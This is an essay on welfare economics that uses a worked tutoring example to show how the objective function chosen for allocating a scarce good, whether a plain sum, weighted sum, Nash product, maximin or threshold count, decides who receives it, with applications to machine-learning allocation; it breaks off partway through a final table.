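# Implicit distributive values in objective functions: how maximising one measure of welfare decides who gets what

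## What does an objective function decide when something is scarce?

Schools, hospitals, lenders and relief agencies regularly have less to give than people could use, and many of them decide who gets what by calculation. They choose a quantity, such as exam marks gained, years of life saved or loans repaid, and look for the decision that makes it as large as possible. That quantity is the objective function. It can also be something to minimise, as a parcel firm's route planner may do with miles driven. When the resource is scarce, the calculation also determines who goes without, whether or not anyone considered that when choosing the quantity.

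Welfare economists, who rank states of society by how well people fare in them, have studied this question for over a century, and moral philosophers have debated it too. Computer scientists began studying it more recently, because trained models now help to ration loans, school places and aid.

### Ana, Ben and twelve hours

An allocation is a complete statement of how much of the good each person receives. For a household with one car, it is the list of who has the car on which day. A smaller case will carry most of the argument here. A school has 12 hours of a tutor's time and two pupils who want it, Ana and Ben, who now stand on the same mark. Each hour raises Ana's mark by 3 points and Ben's by 1, and the twelfth hour works as well as the first. These are some of the possible splits:

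| Hours for Ana | Hours for Ben | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Reasonable people could defend several of these rows, and the arithmetic so far does not settle which is best.

Exam points are the welfare measure in this case, the scale on which one person's benefit is recorded. A family comparing holidays might use days of sunshine or the rating each member gives the week afterwards, and the two measures could favour different places. A welfare function is a rule that combines everyone's welfare levels into one number so that allocations can be ranked. For example, a teacher could judge a class by its average mark or by its lowest mark, which are two different welfare functions.

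Many welfare functions also contain welfare weights, which set how much one unit of each person's benefit counts in the total. Parents who would give up two hours of their own sleep for one hour of the baby's are giving the baby a weight of two. The plain sum gives everybody a weight of one, so an extra unit adds the same amount whoever receives it. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) calls this rule "Benthamite", an older name that comes from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism.

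Pareto efficiency settles less than people often think. An allocation is Pareto-efficient when no available change would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. If two colleagues have each picked up the lunch the other ordered, the allocation is not Pareto-efficient, because a swap would help both. The allocation is also inefficient if a school gives Ana 6 hours and Ben 4 and lets the last 2 go to waste. But every row of the table is Pareto-efficient, including the one in which Ben gets nothing, because any hour added for one pupil is taken from the other.

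Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, therefore separate the question of how to reach an efficient state (efficiency) from the question of which of the many efficient states to prefer (equity). Efficiency is little help with the second question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that most changes in public policy hurt some group to benefit another, and that the Pareto principle cannot settle these cases because it counts a change as better only when it improves things for everyone. Choosing among the rows requires some other criterion.

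### Three choices inside one objective

That something is the objective function, and it is really several decisions packed together. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem in one line:

maximise W(U(d)), with d taken from the set S

Here d is the allocation, a list of what each person gets. U converts d into a list of each person's benefit, and the welfare function W converts that list into a single number. S is the set of allocations that the budget and the rules permit. In the worked example, a bank decides on mortgages, so d is the amount it lends each applicant, from nothing up to the sum requested, and S reflects the bank's budget and the total risk it will bear. Someone has to choose U, W and S before a computer can start, and each choice can change who gets the good.

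U is the decision about what counts as a benefit. Suppose the school counts passes rather than points, and the pass mark is 9 points above where both pupils now stand. Ana needs 3 hours to reach it and Ben needs 9. Only one split of the 12 hours gets them both through (the fourth row of the table), so a school that counts passes will give Ben three quarters of the tutor's time. A school that adds up points will favour Ana. The two schools have the same pupils, tutor and method of adding up, and differ only in what they count as a benefit.

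Rosenfeld and Xu describe a similar case. A school has money to help some students pass an exit exam, and it trains a model on past programmes to predict which students the help will work for. They object that choosing students this way leaves out how much each student would benefit from passing, which may vary a great deal.

Defining U also requires deciding whose benefits to count. Chen and Hooker note that the parties to a mortgage decision might include the bank, its stockholders and the wider community, but they consider only the applicants for simplicity. That is reasonable in an example, but in a real lending system, leaving a party out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

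W is where the weights come in. In the form that Rosenfeld and Xu use, the planner multiplies each person's benefit by a weight and averages the results. With two pupils it makes no difference whether one averages or adds, so the score is

W = (Ana's weight × Ana's gain) + (Ben's weight × Ben's gain)

With both weights at 1, an hour adds 3 to the score if Ana has it and 1 if Ben does. If Ben's weight rises to 4, an hour adds 4 when he has it, more than the 3 it adds when Ana does. At a weight of exactly 3, every row of the table ties at 36. Each pupil's rate of learning stays the same throughout. In the mortgage case, Chen and Hooker would let W favour disadvantaged applicants even where their chance of default is somewhat higher.

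The set S looks the most like plain fact, and often it is, as with the limit of 12 hours. But if the school also has a rule that no pupil may take more than 8 hours, and it uses all the tutor's time, Ben gets at least 4 however the formula treats him. If instead the tutor comes only in the late afternoon, when Ben has a job, he gets nothing, and the formula doesn't show why. Rosenfeld and Xu similarly warn that an admissions rule guaranteeing equal acceptance rates between groups can fail in practice if members of the minority group do not choose to apply.

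Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, hold that one should judge whether an objective is ethically suitable independently of the constraints a society faces. That seems right ethically, since a shortage of tutors is no reason to change one's mind about what pupils deserve. But explaining why Ben got 4 hours also requires looking at the constraints. An 8-hour cap reflects a view about distribution just as a weight does, even though it is outside the function being maximised.

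### Adding one person's benefit to another's

The plain sum requires a unit of Ana's benefit to be comparable with a unit of Ben's. Whether the units are comparable depends on what kind of information the numbers carry.

Ordinal numbers show only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first and second but not how far apart they were. Cardinal numbers also show the relative size of gaps. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as big as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit.

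Cardinal numbers are still not enough for adding up gains across people. Suppose the two pupils sit different tests, Ana's marked out of 100 and Ben's out of 20. Ana gains 3 points an hour and Ben gains 1, so an hour given to Ana adds more to the total. If the school re-marks Ben's test out of 100, his gain becomes 5 points an hour, and an hour given to him adds more. Each scale works for comparing one pupil's own gains, but there was no exchange rate between the two scales until the choice of marking scheme set one by accident.

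The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the ranking of allocations by total welfare stays the same if we multiply everybody's welfare numbers by the same positive constant and add a different constant to each person's. For example, giving Ben a head start of 40 marks raises the total of every allocation by 40, so their order doesn't change. Multiplying different people's numbers by different constants can change the ranking, as re-marking Ben's test did.

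Adding up welfare needs a common unit but no common zero, so someone can compute the plain sum without knowing which of the two people is worse off. Ranking outcomes by how the worst-off person fares instead requires comparing people's levels of welfare, but it doesn't require a common unit for gains.

Blackorby and Bossert survey a result that goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a ranking uses only ordinal information about each person's welfare, with no comparisons between people. Suppose also that it counts any change that benefits everybody as an improvement, and that it doesn't jump when welfare changes by a tiny amount. Then the ranking must be a dictatorship, which follows the welfare of one fixed person and ignores everyone else's. No ranking can meet these conditions and also be impartial between people.

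Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal information does not solve the problem. Comparing two allocations takes only two numbers for each person, and stretching and shifting a person's scale can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. The extra information about the gaps between numbers therefore does not affect the comparison.

Some dispute that comparisons of welfare are indispensable. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) finds that the claim "is refuted beyond appeal" on a narrow reading, but that a broader reading fits the current state of the field. *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that a ranking can be built from people's ordinal preferences alone if it draws on how each person views other possible bundles of goods, including those that other people hold. It adds that this still compares people, though in a wider sense than comparing their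 utilities.

The plain sum cannot avoid needing a common unit, and choosing that unit is partly a value judgement. The economist Lionel Robbins is known for a 1932 work that encouraged economists to keep such judgements out of their science. According to the same entry, he explained in 1981 that he had wanted only to clarify the normative status of comparisons between people, which he considered useful and necessary. In the main example, Ana and Ben sit the same test, so a point represents the same amount of correct work for both. That doesn't establish that a point does as much for Ben's life as for Ana's, but a school that adds their points together assumes it does.

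### Is a single measure ever silent about distribution?

The thesis at issue is that anyone who ranks allocations by a single number takes a position on how the good should be distributed, even when the number looks purely technical. Rosenfeld and Xu argue this for machine learning. A model that sorts people into categories usually has accuracy as its objective, meaning the share of cases it gets right. If people benefit from correct predictions about themselves, and no available model is right about everybody, then correct predictions are scarce, and maximising accuracy distributes them by giving each person equal weight. On their account, any unweighted average is "in effect making a statement about how value should be distributed".

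One could object that the plain sum of welfare takes no position on distribution. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes it as "indifferent to distributive concerns". It ranks a world where half the people have welfare 1 and the other half have 0 as equal to a world where everybody has 0.5.

But ranking those two worlds as equally good is still a judgement, and anyone who thinks the second is better disagrees with it. The plain sum makes that judgement, whereas the Pareto principle doesn't rank the two worlds at all. If the unequal world's total were even slightly higher, the plain sum would rank that world as better.

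The reply has some force against the stronger thesis that the measure always determines who gets what. With Ben's weight at exactly 3, every way of dividing all of the tutor's time ties for first place, so something else, perhaps alphabetical order on the register, has to decide. If the tutor had unlimited hours, nobody would have to give up time for someone else. The thesis is safest as a claim about how a measure ranks the options. How much a measure changes who gets what depends on how much people's gains differ and which options are available.

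A formula can put into effect a value that the person who chose it does not hold. A head teacher may believe firmly in helping whoever has fallen behind, yet buy software that maximises total points and so gives Ben's points no extra weight. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* contains a real example. The paper studies allocation under differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. It names two alternatives to adding up welfare that are more sensitive to distribution, multiplying everyone's welfare together or maximising the lowest, but leaves both for later work because a single person at zero would reduce either objective to zero. The paper weights everyone equally for mathematical reasons, since sums of bounded numbers are much easier to handle under privacy limits.

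The gap makes allocations hard to interpret from outside. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, begin by asking whether a policy prioritises some people because they benefit more or because it favours them. If a school gives Ana all 12 hours, either equal weights or a preference for Ana would explain it. They also list reasons why the preferences implied by an allocation may differ from the policymaker's. The policymaker may have been wrong about who would benefit. A school that meant only to maximise points could give Ben the hours because it mistakenly thought he learned faster. The ranking may also have depended on a characteristic the analyst left out. And sometimes the allocation came out of bargaining between several parties, in which case the implied weights may match nobody's view.

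## Why does maximising a total favour some people over others?

A school can maximise the total by handing out its tutoring one hour at a time, giving each hour to the student who would gain the most from it. In the tutor example, Ana gains 3 points an hour and Ben gains 1, so Ana gets all 12 hours.

Maximising a total favours people with a high marginal benefit, which is the amount that one more unit would add for them. The pupils' starting marks don't affect who is favoured, because they add the same amount to every total. Somebody can be very badly off and still have a low marginal benefit.

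### When each hour helps less than the last

Many goods have diminishing returns. A second coat, for example, is worth less than the first. Suppose Ana's first hour now adds 12 points, her second 11, and so on down to 1 for the twelfth. Ben's first hour adds 6, his second 5, and so on down to 1 for the sixth, after which he learns nothing more.

A school that wants the largest total gives Ana the first six hours, because even her sixth adds 7 points, while Ben's first would add only 6. Ana's seventh would also add 6, so the school then alternates between them until the hours run out. Ana ends up with 9 hours and Ben with 3, and the last hour each received added 4 points.

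*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) describes how to divide a cake to maximise total utility when each extra slice does a person less good than the one before. The total is largest when everyone's marginal utility is equal, so that one more crumb would add the same amount whoever ate it. Where exact equality is impossible, the planner stops when no further transfer would benefit one person more than it harmed the other. This equality at the margin is compatible with very unequal results. Ana and Ben have equal marginal utility, but Ana gains 72 points overall and Ben gains 15.

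Diminishing returns help Ben only because the school has enough hours for Ana's gains to fall. If it had 6 hours to give instead of 12, maximising the total would again leave him with none. A very tight budget can therefore concentrate a good on a few people even when a larger budget would have spread it.

### The weights behind an efficient split

The table lists every Pareto-efficient way to divide the 12 hours into whole hours. The last column shows which weights on Ben's points would make each split the best, with Ana's weight fixed at 1.

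| Hours for Ana | Hours for Ben | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 78 | 0 | 78 | 0 to 0.17 |
| 11 | 1 | 77 | 6 | 83 | 0.17 to 0.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 75 | 11 | 86 | 0.4 to 0.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 72 | 15 | 87 | 0.75 to 1.33 |
| 8 | 4 | 68 | 18 | 86 | 1.33 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 63 | 20 | 83 | 2.5 to 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 57 | 21 | 78 | 6 or more |

For a split of 8 hours for Ana and 4 for Ben to maximise the weighted total, Ben's points must count at least 1.33 times as much as Ana's, because his fourth hour adds 3 points and she would have gained 4 from it. His points must also count no more than 2.5 times as much as hers, because a fifth hour would add only 2 points for him and she would lose 5.

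Every row is best under some set of weights, which illustrates a general result in welfare economics. Each achievable pair of gains can be drawn as a point on a graph, with Ana's gain on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The set of these points is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. When the set is convex, every Pareto-efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of benefits in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive.

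All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its slope. An efficient point lies on the outer edge of the set. If that edge never curves inwards, a straight line can touch it at that point with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which that point maximises the weighted sum.

So a school that picks any row of the table acts as if it gave certain weights to each pupil's points. Equal weights are one possibility, and they lead to the fourth row. A school that picks the fifth row is no less rational or efficient, but acts as if Ben's points were worth somewhat more.

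*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* gives a formula for these weights under diminishing returns, in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to how much one more unit would benefit them. If someone already has so much of a good that another unit would barely help, only a high weight on that person could make the allocation the best one. The paper extends the result to trained models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and concludes that for any model, some set of weights makes its decisions optimal. But the formula makes everyone's weighted gain equal, so when loans can't be divided, the model's selection ties with every other selection of the same number of people.

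The original tutor example, in which every hour is as good as the last, has the same limitation. Its efficient points lie on a straight line, so maximising a weighted sum gives Ana all the hours if Ben's weight is below 3 and gives Ben all of them if it is above 3. At exactly 3, every split gives the same weighted sum, so 6 hours each is no better than 9 and 3. No fixed pair of weights in this example can therefore express the view that 6 and 6 is better than every other split.

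The result can also fail outright if the set isn't convex. Sen mentions increasing marginal utility as a problem. Suppose both pupils learn slowly at first, so that 6 hours bring either of them 10 points and 12 hours bring 36. An even split is Pareto-efficient, since any other split leaves one pupil with less than 10. Its weighted sum is 10 times the sum of the two weights, but giving all the hours to whichever pupil has the higher weight scores at least 18 times that sum. No weights make the even split best, so a school that chooses it isn't acting as if it were maximising a weighted sum.

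### When the largest total favours the poor

Maximising a total can also favour people who are worse off, as it often does with money. Economists commonly assume that utility, a number for how well a person fares, rises with the logarithm of income, so every doubling of income adds the same amount. The utility of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to income, so it adds five times as much for someone with an income of £10,000 as for someone with £50,000.

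Under this assumption, the plain sum supports a good deal of redistribution. Taking a pound from the person on 50,000 raises the total as long as more than 20p reaches the person on 10,000. If nothing is lost on the way, further transfers keep raising the total until both have 30,000.

Maximising total utility can produce equal shares without any concern for equality. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity", because the shares are equal only if everyone happens to get the same utility from the same income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative economics discusses a measure of inequality based on how much total income a society could give up in exchange for equality and still have the same welfare. For incomes of 10,000 and 50,000, with welfare measured as a sum of logarithms, the answer is about a quarter. The entry explains that this figure reflects only how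 fast people's utility levels off as income rises, which is an empirical fact about them, and not an aversion to inequality.

Two people can support the same transfer from rich to poor for different reasons. One thinks a pound benefits a poor person more than a rich person, and the other thinks a benefit of a given size matters more when a poor person receives it. They may disagree when a poor person would gain less from a pound than a rich person would.

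### Sen's disabled person and Nozick's monster

Sen describes a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a second person, whom he calls a "pleasure-wizard". Maximising their total utility means giving the pleasure-wizard the higher income. If both follow the logarithmic pattern and there is £60,000 to share, the pleasure-wizard gets £40,000 and the disabled person £20,000, because at those incomes an extra pound adds the same utility for each of them. The disabled person is then worse off both because they get less utility from the same income and because they receive less income.

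Sen's objection concerns people who have lower welfare overall and also gain less than others from an extra pound. He says only that such cases can't be ruled out. A disability can instead lower someone's overall welfare while raising what they gain from an extra pound, as it might when the money goes towards a wheelchair. Maximising the plain sum would then favour the disabled person.

Sen also treats utility as a description of how people actually fare. Someone could instead scale the numbers to reflect moral importance, by assigning a high "marginal utility" to the disabled person's income because it seems more urgent. Maximising the sum would then give the right answer by definition. Sen finds this version of utilitarianism uncontroversial mainly because it has so little content.

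One can reject the plain sum without giving the disadvantaged absolute priority. Sen points out that anyone who gives some weight to disadvantage, as well as to the size of the gain, has already departed from the plain sum. In the table above, a weight of 1.5 on Ben's points is enough to move one hour to him.

The best-known extreme case is the "utility monster", which the philosopher Robert Nozick describes in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A utility monster gains enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Maximising total happiness then seems to require everyone else to give up everything for the monster, which Nozick finds unacceptable. He raises the case while discussing how to treat animals. He argues that if people always gain more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses, maximising total happiness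 where animals are concerned makes animals too subordinate to people.

The monster gets everything only if its gains never taper off. Under the logarithmic pattern, someone who gets 99 times as much utility from money as the other person would receive £59,400 of the £60,000, but not all of it, because the other person's last few pounds become more and more valuable. Such a monster need not be a fantasy, since Ana has the same kind of advantage over Ben in the original tutor example. Her advantage is only three to one, but he gets nothing because it never shrinks over the 12 hours.

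Both cases are objections to the idea that the largest total is the best outcome, not to the arithmetic. Defenders of the plain sum have replies, which belong in a discussion of whether it can be justified.

### Robbins, Bergson and Samuelson on value judgements

The claim that facts alone cannot rank every allocation has a long history in economics. Robbins (1932) held that "Economics is neutral as between ends." For example, he was convinced that a minimum wage caused unemployment, but he saw nothing in economics that entitled an economist to call the policy uneconomical if a society understood this and thought the gain worth the loss. An economist could still take somebody's values as given and work out which policies followed from them. Robbins imagined a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation, whose members would probably never agree on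 the ethics of charging interest but might well agree on what happens when the state regulates the rate.

Many economists of the 1930s and 1940s responded by trying to give advice without weighing one person's gain against another's. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) describes how this "new welfare economics" relied on Pareto efficiency, which gave little guidance on real policy choices. He cites Hildreth, who argued in 1953 that going beyond Pareto efficiency requires comparing people's satisfactions, and that the only open question is which comparisons to make. Chipman and Moore concluded in 1978 that the programme had failed by its own standard.

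Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson took a different approach. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) describe the social welfare function that Bergson introduced in 1938 as a culmination of the new welfare economists' work. It has the same form as the W(U(d)) that Chen and Hooker use for mortgages, and choosing W requires ethical judgement. According to the National Academies Press memoir *Abram Bergson*, he made clear how to distinguish such judgements from claims that evidence can test, a problem Robbins had not adequately addressed.

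According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bergson and Samuelson accepted the need to compare people and meant to do so through principles of fairness, but never specified those principles. Samuelson wrote in 1947 that economists may properly study the consequences of value judgements they don't share. Like Robbins, he expected the values to come from outside economics. Bergson and Samuelson added a place for these values in the formula, which can't rank anything until someone supplies them.

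Some later writers reject Robbins's sharp separation of ethics and economics. Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues that neither of his two arguments for it supports so strong a conclusion. One of them is David Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". But the claim about rankings doesn't depend on that separation. Even someone who thinks facts and values are hard to disentangle can see that we can't tell from the pupils' rates of learning whether 72 points for Ana and 15 for Ben are better than 68 and 18.

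### Is efficiency a neutral alternative?

A school that aims only for Pareto efficiency still has to choose who gets what. In the example with diminishing returns, there are 13 ways to divide the 12 hours into whole hours, which gives 78 pairs of splits to compare. The Pareto criterion ranks 21 of these pairs. In each of the 21, Ben has at least 6 hours under both splits, and one wastes more hours on him than the other. The criterion does not rank the other 57 pairs, which include every pair of efficient splits. It rules out waste but leaves the school with seven splits to choose from.

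Efficiency could look more decisive if the school changed the timetable only when nobody would lose. The starting point would then settle everything. If Ana already had all 12 hours, she would keep them, and if the pupils had started with 6 each, that split would stay. Such a rule would be hard to call neutral, because it gives whoever holds the good a veto over sharing it. Waldmann (2014) makes the underlying point in *Welfare Economics* that if economists have no basis for judging whether moving bread from one person to another improves overall welfare, that is no evidence against moving it.

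The Pareto criterion also contains a value judgement, though a mild one. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), explains that the new welfare economists defined the criterion in terms of individual preferences and then added, as a separate ethical step, that a change that is better for individuals is better for society. Most people accept that step, but someone who objects to the gap between Ana and Ben for its own sake might reject it if the change helped only Ana.

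### Can there be a value that nobody holds?

The other objection is to the word "implicit". Values belong to people, so if the head teacher never thought about how to weigh Ben's points against Ana's, it seems odd to say that the timetable contains a view on it.

Mongin distinguishes evaluative statements, which use words such as "good" or "just", from value judgements, which people make by sincerely asserting such statements. An actor playing Hamlet speaks Hamlet's evaluative statements but makes no value judgements by doing so. By this test, "9 hours for Ana and 3 for Ben produce the largest total" is a factual statement that a computer can check, while "9 and 3 is the best split" is evaluative. A head teacher makes a value judgement by sincerely saying this, but not by signing the timetable without thinking about it.

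The objection is right that nobody need have made a judgement, but the hours go to the same pupils either way. The procedure picks 9 and 3 over 8 and 4, as somebody would if they judged the first split better and acted on that judgement. It is safest to call the value implicit only in the sense that the procedure matches an evaluative statement, without implying that anybody believes the statement. The match is also loose, because any weight on Ben's points between 0.75 and 1.33 would produce the same timetable. This is one reason it is hard to recover weights from real allocations.

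The match matters once someone has to defend the result. If Ben's parents complain and the head replies that the school made the best use of the tutor's time, she is asserting the evaluative statement. She could instead reply that all the parents had agreed to the rule in advance, which would commit her to thinking the process fair but not to thinking the outcome best.

On Robbins's account, to choose rationally is to choose "with complete awareness of the alternatives rejected". Moving one hour from Ana to Ben would cost Ana 4 points, gain Ben 3 and lower the total by 1. A head who saw only the recommended timetable did not knowingly reject that alternative. If someone shows her the table and she keeps the 9 and 3 because its total is larger, she adopts the weighting as her own view.

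## Which formulas express other views about distribution?

A weighted sum with fixed weights suits the view that some people's benefits matter more because of something known in advance. For example, a school might count every point twice for pupils in foster care, however well they do. In the original tutor example, a sum of this kind can't single out an even split between Ana and Ben as the best option.

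Someone who wants Ana and Ben to share the tutor usually thinks instead that Ben's next point matters more while he is behind and less as he catches up. To express this view, a formula must give each person a weight that depends on how well they are doing.

### Weights that fall as people do better

Economists and engineers often use a family of welfare functions with one adjustable number, α, for inequality aversion. If u is one person's welfare, the function adds up this expression for everybody:

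u^(1−α) / (1−α)

α can be zero or any positive number. At α = 1 the expression would involve dividing by zero, so the logarithm of u takes its place. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who in 1970 took a formula for how much people dislike risk and used it for how much a society dislikes inequality.

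One more unit of welfare for a person at level u adds u^(−α) to the score, so u^(−α) is that person's welfare weight. At α = 0, everyone's weight is 1 and the score is the plain sum of everyone's welfare. At α = 1, someone with twice as much welfare as another person has half the weight, and at α = 2 they have a quarter. Any α above zero therefore expresses the priority view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

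Suppose the school measures welfare by points gained. With A hours Ana gains 3A points, and with B hours Ben gains B. A little more time for Ana adds to the score at a rate of 3 × (3A)^(−α), and for Ben at a rate of B^(−α). At the best split these rates are equal, since otherwise the school could raise the score by moving a few minutes from one pupil to the other. Setting them equal and solving for the ratio of hours gives

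B / A = 3^((α−1)/α)

The table shows the results, with a for Ana's gain and b for Ben's.

| Rule | What the school maximises | Ben's hours | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (α = 0) | a + b | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| α = 0.5 | 2√a + 2√b | 3 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Nash product (α = 1) | a × b | 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| α = 2 | −1/a − 1/b | 7.6 | 13.2 | 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Maximin (α → ∞) | the smaller of a and b | 9 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

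As α rises, Ben's gain goes from 0 to 9 and the total halves. A small α makes very little difference here. At α = 0.1, Ben gets about two seconds with the tutor.

At every split in the table with a positive, finite α, Ben's next point counts exactly three times as much as Ana's. When the weights were fixed, this ratio made every split tie. Here the weights change with the split, so for each of these values of α only one split gives that ratio.

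Chen and Hooker tested several of these rules on loan decisions, using a public German dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings. They trained a model on 800 of them, used it to predict how likely each of the other 200 was to repay, and divided a fixed budget among those 200. Under the plain sum, older applicants got a larger share of the money they had asked for than applicants under 35. The Nash product narrowed this gap, even though the welfare function did not include age, but the overall share of requests granted fell. The size of the effect means little, because Chen and Hooker generated the requested amounts at random. They also measured the benefit of a loan as its amount times the predicted chance of repayment, which favours safer borrowers.

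### Multiplying people's gains

Adding logarithms ranks allocations in the same order as multiplying the original numbers, so at α = 1 the school maximises the product of the two gains. Economists call this the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed maximising it in 1950 for two people bargaining over a shared gain. Maximising the product is also known as proportional fairness in engineering.

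The Nash product expresses the view that transfers should be judged by percentage changes in welfare. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) explain in *The Price of Fairness* that a transfer counts as fair by Nash's standard if the gainer's welfare rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls. If Ana has 9 hours and Ben has 3, moving one hour from her to him takes 3 of her 27 points, or 11%, and raises his points by a third. At 6 hours each, moving another hour would lower her points by a sixth and raise his by a sixth, so the school stops there.

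Nash derived the rule from four conditions. The choice should waste nothing, treat people alike if their situations are alike, ignore the units in which each person's welfare is measured, and stay the same when an option that wasn't chosen disappears. Only maximising the product meets all four. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with the requirement that if one person could get more at every level of welfare the other might demand, that person should not end up with less. Their rule gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have had. Ana could have had up to 36 points and Ben up to 12, and the rule gives each of them half, or 18 and 6. Nash's rule gives the same result here.

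The product also penalises leaving anybody with almost nothing. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to allocate indivisible items among people by maximising the average logarithm of the value each person receives. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so training pushes the network away from allocations that give someone almost no value.

### Starting with whoever has least

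As α grows, the worse-off of two people gets more and more relative weight, and in the limit only the lowest level of welfare counts. This is maximin, which Chen and Hooker connect with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequality is acceptable only as far as it improves the position of the worst-off. Once Ana and Ben have 9 points each, a school following maximin would refuse to take one point from Ben even if Ana would gain 100.

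Maximin and the Nash product can both leave a lot undecided. Suppose the class has a third pupil, Cal, who is too ill this term to learn anything. The lowest gain and the product of the gains are then zero however the school uses the tutor, so both formulas rank every timetable equally, including one that never uses the tutor.

Leximin is a version of maximin that breaks such ties by comparing the second lowest levels when the lowest are equal, then the third lowest if those are equal too, and so on. Cal's gain is zero whatever the school does, so it would turn to the next lowest gain and again give Ana and Ben 9 points each.

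Chen and Hooker also describe a compromise by Hooker and Williams, which favours the worst-off until that lowers the total too much and then switches to the plain sum. Someone chooses a number Δ to set that limit. With two people, the score is the plain sum if their gains differ by more than Δ, and otherwise it is Δ plus twice the lower gain. For Ana and Ben, 9 points each scores 18 + Δ, and giving Ana everything scores 36 if Δ is below 36. The school therefore picks 9 points each if Δ is above 18.

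Δ is easier to interpret than α here because it is the number of points the head would give up to bring the pupils level. But the outcome switches from one extreme to the other at Δ = 18, and no value of Δ makes 18 and 6 the best split. Chen and Hooker point out that in larger groups the rule can also ignore gains to people who are nearly as badly off as the worst-off person.

### Counting people above a line

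Schools often count passes, and governments count households above a poverty line. Maximising the number of people who reach a minimum expresses the view that everyone should have enough. Gains that leave someone below the minimum or raise someone further above it don't change the count.

Suppose three pupils have marks of 48, 46 and 30, the pass mark is 50, and each would gain one point per hour of teaching. The school has 6 hours to give. If it maximises the number of passes, it will spend 2 hours on the first pupil and 4 on the second, only because their marks are close to the pass mark, and the pupil on 30 will get nothing. Maximin would give that pupil all 6 hours. The sum of the marks would be the same however the school divided the hours, since all three pupils learn at the same rate.

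Minimising the number of people in poverty can justify taking money from the poorest. If the poverty line is £100 a week, moving £5 from someone on £60 to someone on £96 reduces the number of poor people by one. Minimising the total amount by which people fall below the line would rule out this transfer, because it raises that total by £1.

The rule is also very sensitive to exactly where the pass mark is set. If it is 9 points above Ana and Ben's current scores, counting passes leads to the same split as maximin. If it is 10 points above, only one of them can pass, and counting passes gives no reason to choose one over the other. A threshold rule makes more sense when the benefit is all or nothing, as with a course of treatment that works only if the patient completes it.

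### What does a value of α commit someone to?

The Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, is a basic test of whether a rule favours equality. It applies when welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, leaving the total unchanged and narrowing the gap between them. The weak form requires that the rule not rank this transfer as a change for the worse, and the strong form requires that the rule rank it as an improvement.

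Every α above zero meets the strong form, as long as everyone has some welfare. The plain sum meets only the weak form, because it treats the two situations as equally good. Counting people above a line fails both, since moving £5 from someone on £102 to someone on £60 would increase the number of poor people. A weighted sum can also fail if the better-off person has the higher weight.

The principle doesn't help with Ana and Ben, because when an hour moves from her to him, she loses 3 points and he gains only 1. In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun illustrated this kind of case by imagining money carried from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. He asked how much leakage people would accept before they preferred to stop.

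Each value of α implies an answer. A small transfer is worthwhile if the fraction that arrives is more than

(the poorer person's level / the richer person's level)^α

When the school moves time from Ana to Ben, he gains only a third of what she loses. With α = 1, the school keeps moving time until his total gain is a third of hers, and with α = 2, until it is 58% of hers.

Atkinson's index expresses the same attitude for the whole distribution. It is the share of total income that a society could give up without lowering its welfare, as measured with the chosen α, if the rest were shared equally. The table applies both ideas to the earlier incomes of £10,000 and £50,000.

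| α | Pence of each pound that must arrive | Share of all income worth giving up for equality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 13% |
| 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 44% |
| α → ∞ | almost none | 67% |

Someone who chooses α = 2 judges that two people having £16,667 each would be as good as one having £10,000 and the other £50,000. Anyone who finds that absurd would need a lower α. Since the table applies α directly to incomes, the choice may also reflect a belief that an extra pound benefits rich people less.

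Atkinson's index is a poor objective on its own. It is zero both when Ana and Ben gain 9 points each and when they gain 3 each and the tutor wastes 8 hours. Other measures that record only inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, have the same defect. A school that uses one has to combine it with something that rewards larger gains.

### When the units change

If the school re-marks Ben's work so that an hour brings him 5 points instead of 1, most of the rules divide the hours differently.

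| Rule | Ben's hours before | Ben's hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 12 |
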